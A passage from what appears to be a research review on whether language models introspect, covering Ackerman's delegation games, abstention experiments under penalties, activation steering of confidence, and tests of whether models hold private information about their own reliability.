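Ackerman then checked whether the models recognized their ignorance but failed to act on it. He asked six models directly whether they knew for certain what the container held. They were right 61.5% of the time on average, compared with 95% when he asked whether their teammate knew. He also replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, including a reminder that things can happen while someone is out of the room. Six of seven capable models then chose the right action every time in the self-knowledge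 task, so they could use this information but had not extracted it from the story.

The scoring makes the failure look somewhat worse than it is. Asking a truthful teammate uses half a point and earns one, a net gain of 0.5. Passing earns one point if the apple is still in the box, so it is the better choice if the probability of that is above 50%. The rules don't state this probability, so a model could know that it might be wrong and still sensibly pass. The poor answers to the direct question suggest that this doesn't fully explain the failure.

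The comparison between self and teammate is also uneven. When a teammate has outdated information, the player has watched someone switch the object, but when the player's own information may be outdated, it has to consider a switch that nobody described. Models may find such unseen possibilities hard to track for anyone, and then the gap would not be specific to self-knowledge.

With written reasoning, several recent models reached human level on the self-knowledge task. In the apple scenario, GPT-5 passed when it had to act immediately. When it could reason first, it noted that the players still in the room might have moved the apple, then asked its teammate.

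Models tended to do better when their reasoning referred to the player as "I" rather than "you," although heavy use of "I" often came with repeated insistence that the player knew the answer. When Ackerman made the scenarios harder by adding more changes in what the characters knew, the reasoning models did worse at tracking other players but not at the self-knowledge task. He takes this as suggestive evidence that they solve the self-knowledge task without keeping a running record of what they know.

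## Is it introspection, and does later research agree?

To call Ackerman's results introspection is to make three claims: that a model's confidence drives its decisions, that this confidence contains information private to the model, and that the model represents its own state instead of merely reacting to it. Some of these claims could be true of a model without the others. For example, if a model delegated every question that language models generally find hard, its choices would follow its confidence but reveal nothing specific to that model.

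### Does confidence drive decisions?

Ackerman's evidence is correlational. He measured the models' entropy but could not change it to see whether delegation changed too. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on one model in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, after a first stage that resembles the Pass Game. In that stage, four models answered 1,000 four-option questions made from SimpleQA, then answered them again with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer and advised caution, although every question had one.

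GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence when first asked, measured from its token probabilities, predicted whether it would abstain about ten times as strongly as any alternative the researchers tried. The alternatives were how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with shuffled options, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and a numerical summary of the question's meaning.

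This agrees with Ackerman's finding that entropy predicts delegation, but he also found that surface cues often predicted it just as well. The alternatives the researchers tested may have been too weak to show this. Their summary of meaning kept only 23% of the variation in the full representation, and their Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions. They also didn't ask GPT-4o how hard people would find each question, which was one of Ackerman's most useful controls.

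Confidence also left much of GPT-4o's behavior unexplained. Confidence alone scored only 0.106 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. When GPT-4o could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Assuming its answers stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. As in the Delegate Game, a model can act on its confidence without gaining much from it.

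The researchers then changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where it only slightly did. They subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a direction, which they added to or subtracted from Gemma's activations on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these without intervention, 66.5% when pushed toward low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed toward high confidence.

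This is strong evidence that something along that direction controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers sorted the questions by a margin:

margin = confidence in the best answer − confidence in abstaining

The direction therefore includes Gemma's inclination to choose the abstain option. Weakening that inclination would reduce abstention even if confidence in the answers had no effect. But the two groups differed more in their confidence in the best answer (64% versus 29%) than in abstaining (12% versus 27%), so confidence in the answers probably contributes.

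Kumaran and colleagues attribute about 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering. But their measure of this shift includes the probability of the abstain option, which is very close to the outcome they want to explain. They could avoid this problem by taking the direction from the first run, when abstaining was not an option. They chose the second run because researchers usually take such directions from the setting where they will use them. The first run does contain a usable signal, because a simple linear model explained up to 58% of the variation in Gemma's confidence from its activations just before it answered. That supports Ackerman's guess that a correlate of the token probabilities exists earlier in the network.

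### Why do models keep answering when mistakes are costly?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* Their test, RiskEval, gives a model one point for a right answer, takes away λ points for a wrong one, and gives zero for abstaining. If the model's chance of being right is c, its average score for answering is:

c − λ(1 − c)

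This is at least zero when c(1 + λ) ≥ λ, so the model should answer only when:

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, as in the Pass Game, about 91% (10/11) with a penalty of 10, and 99% with a penalty of 100. With a penalty of 10, a model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering would score an average of 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.2 points.

The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose to 100, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions that they usually got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

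Their stated confidence did contain useful information. When the researchers applied the correct threshold to it, Gemini 3 Flash's average score on Humanity's Last Exam, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.517 to −0.169 at penalties of 10 or more. But a model that abstained every time would have scored zero, so Gemini's stated confidence was still much too high.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may be a poor guide to a model's internal confidence, but that doesn't explain why the models kept answering. Whatever a model's internal confidence is, raising the threshold from 50% to 99% should make it abstain more, unless its confidence almost never falls between those two values.

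These results are compatible with the evidence from GPT-4o and Gemma. A model's confidence can determine which questions it declines even if the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't affect how many it declines. For example, if a model always declined the 5% of questions it was least sure of, its choices would depend on its confidence but not on the penalty.

The closest thing to a conflict is another experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. They told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, and raising the threshold increased abstention. But these models were told the threshold, while models in RiskEval had to work it out from the penalty.

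The wording of the prompt also mattered. With the original instructions, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when it was free to choose. Their results therefore describe models that can be prompted to abstain, while RiskEval shows how readily models answer without such prompting. A direct comparison would give the same model the same questions, once with a penalty of 10 and once with an instruction to answer only above 91% confidence.

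Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied decisions with a fixed penalty in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They first asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family. Ackerman found a more general improvement with capability, but he measured choices about factual and scientific questions rather than stated predictions about code.

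The researchers then offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The stakes were the same as in the Pass Game, but the model saw the result of each contract it accepted. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own inflated estimates. This fits RiskEval, where decisions also mostly matched stated confidence at low penalties but went wrong at penalties of 10 or more.

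The model had a 50% chance of being able to complete each new contract. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of them, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost nothing. Accepting a random half would also make nothing on average, so Sonnet must have had some ability to tell which contracts it could complete, and this ability was hidden when it accepted too many.

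The contracts experiment included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and RiskEval included Gemini 3 Flash, all released after August 2025. But neither study used the Delegate Game or the Second Chance Game, so we can't tell from their results whether the improvement Ackerman saw has continued in newer models.

### Is the information private to the model?

Moran and Whiting tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own ability or just a general sense of which questions are hard for language models. They asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the models in pairs. If the replies reflect individual ability, then when one model says it can answer a question and another says it can't, the first should do better on that question.

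Differences in confidence between two models were almost unrelated to differences in their performance. On general-knowledge questions, the correlation averaged 0.037 on a scale from −1 to 1, and even this disappeared when the two models had similar overall accuracy. On factual benchmarks, the models mostly agreed about which questions were hard and differed in how readily they said yes.

Moran and Whiting also asked selected models the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes replies to predict whether the model would be right. In six of seven comparisons, the average reply across all the models predicted this better than the model's own replies did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUC was 0.750 using all the models' replies and 0.622 using its own. Averaging removes noise, so the average could predict better even if a model's own replies contained some private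 information. The comparison of pairs is better evidence that these replies lack private information.

None of this directly refutes Ackerman, because Moran and Whiting measured models' stated confidence, which his games do not rely on. A model's report might reflect how hard a question is for models in general, while its choice to delegate depends on a signal more specific to that model.

But the finding reveals a gap in Ackerman's controls, which include the model's estimate of how hard a question is for people but not how hard it is for other models. Some questions are easy for people and hard for language models, or the reverse. A model that had learned which questions these are could delegate well without using any information about itself, and none of his controls would fully account for that.

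Other models' baseline results would make a good control. Ackerman ran many models on the same question sets, so he could test whether Grok 3's baseline entropy predicts GPT-4o's delegation as well as GPT-4o's own entropy does. He could also control for the other models' average entropy in his partial correlations.

Suppose, for example, that a model's delegation correlates at 0.3 with its own entropy, and its own entropy correlates at 0.6 with the other models' average. If delegation correlates at 0.5 with that average, the partial correlation with its own entropy is zero, because 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. The model's choices would show no sign of private information. If delegation correlates at only 0.2 with the average, a partial correlation of about 0.23 remains.

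Some evidence suggests that models contain private information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used that model's own activations as it processed the question, and others used a different model's. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. The researchers suspected this was because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions, any two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time.

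They therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's activations did, but on mathematical questions they did no better. This comparison puts the classifier using the other model's activations at a disadvantage, since any signs of that model's success now lead to the wrong prediction. But the same disadvantage applied to the mathematical questions, where there was no gap.

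These classifiers show that researchers can find private information in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Ackerman's game could test whether it does, using the same kind of questions. On questions that GPT-4o and Grok 3 answered differently at baseline, one could check whether each model tends to delegate the ones it got wrong.

Private information may also reflect how firmly a model favors an answer more than whether the answer is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy. Training raised the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. But on questions far from the training material, the predictions mainly followed how concentrated the model's answer probabilities were, a rescaled version of entropy. A model that consistently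 chooses the same wrong answer would therefore predict success. This fits Ackerman's finding that delegation follows entropy more closely than correctness.

### Does the model represent its own state?

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. *Privileged access* means the model must use internal information that is not available from the input alone. *Second-order computation* means it must form a representation about one of its other representations, such as "I arrived at this answer by guessing."

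They argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. The rule could be very accurate, but it would react to a number without representing anything about the model's own processing.

Singh and colleagues do not discuss Ackerman's games, so applying their conditions to the games is an inference. The Delegate Game provides some evidence of privileged access, since entropy still predicts delegation after Ackerman removes the surface cues he measured. A stricter test would train a classifier to predict each model's entropy from the question alone. If the model's actual entropy predicted delegation no better than the classifier's estimate did, the model might be using only the question.

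The game does not establish that the model performs second-order computation. Response competition would work much like the imagined rule, since weak support for every answer would directly make the model more likely to delegate. The decision-only version does not rule this out, because the direct link could exist before the model produces any answer.

The Second Chance Game has a similar problem. Singh and colleagues consider a model that predicts its own behavior by working out internally what it would answer. They count this as privileged access but not second-order computation, because the model can use the answer without representing it as its own. By the same reasoning, even the strongest results in the Second Chance Game would meet only the privileged access condition.

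Ackerman partly answers this by designing the games so that models have to connect what they know about themselves with an arbitrary new response, which makes it harder to rely on memorized introspective language. Elsewhere, he defines introspection as forming and using a representation in which an "I" truthfully has some attitude toward an internal state, such as being unsure of an answer. He doesn't require a particular neuron or mechanism, only that some pattern of activity works as if it had that meaning and that nothing else could explain the behavior. Memorized shortcuts would become a less likely explanation as models succeeded on more kinds of tasks.

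This definition also requires the model to represent its own state, so Ackerman disagrees with Singh and colleagues mainly about how much behavior can prove. Ackerman's reply is a good answer to the idea that models have memorized which questions they are bad at. He also points out that models from several developers succeed, including on obscure facts that nobody is likely to have trained them to recognize as difficult. But a direct link between weak support and delegation would require no such memorization and could operate on many tasks. His games therefore do not meet his own requirement that nothing else could explain the behavior.

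Kumaran and colleagues also showed models their earlier answers and asked them to rate how likely each was to be right. The ratings helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. This could mean that models evaluate their answers separately, as second-order computation requires, though the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove it. The ratings and token probabilities could instead be two imperfect measurements of one simple signal, in which case each would still improve the prediction.

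Other researchers have tested models' access to their activations more directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey inserted patterns representing particular concepts into Claude models' activations, and the best two models noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. He notes that he did not directly show that the models represent their own state. When Singh and colleagues tried a similar test on other models, two that could detect insertions also often reported one when the researchers had only prompted them to be obsessed with a concept. These models may have been detecting that something was odd rather than that someone had altered their activations.

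Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, gave models examples labeled according to the models' own activations. The models learned to report and control some of those activation patterns. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict such labels just as well from the input text, so the task may not require privileged access to the activations.

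Singh and colleagues suggest looking for a signal that the model uses for several purposes and that researchers can separate from simpler cues. For Ackerman's games, this would mean finding an activation pattern that makes a model delegate, hedge its answers and ask for help when it is uncertain. Researchers could then change how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answer options without changing its chance of being right. If the pattern followed only the spread, a simple reaction to that spread would explain the behavior. If it followed the model's reliability across different tasks, the case that the model represents its own uncertainty would be much stronger.
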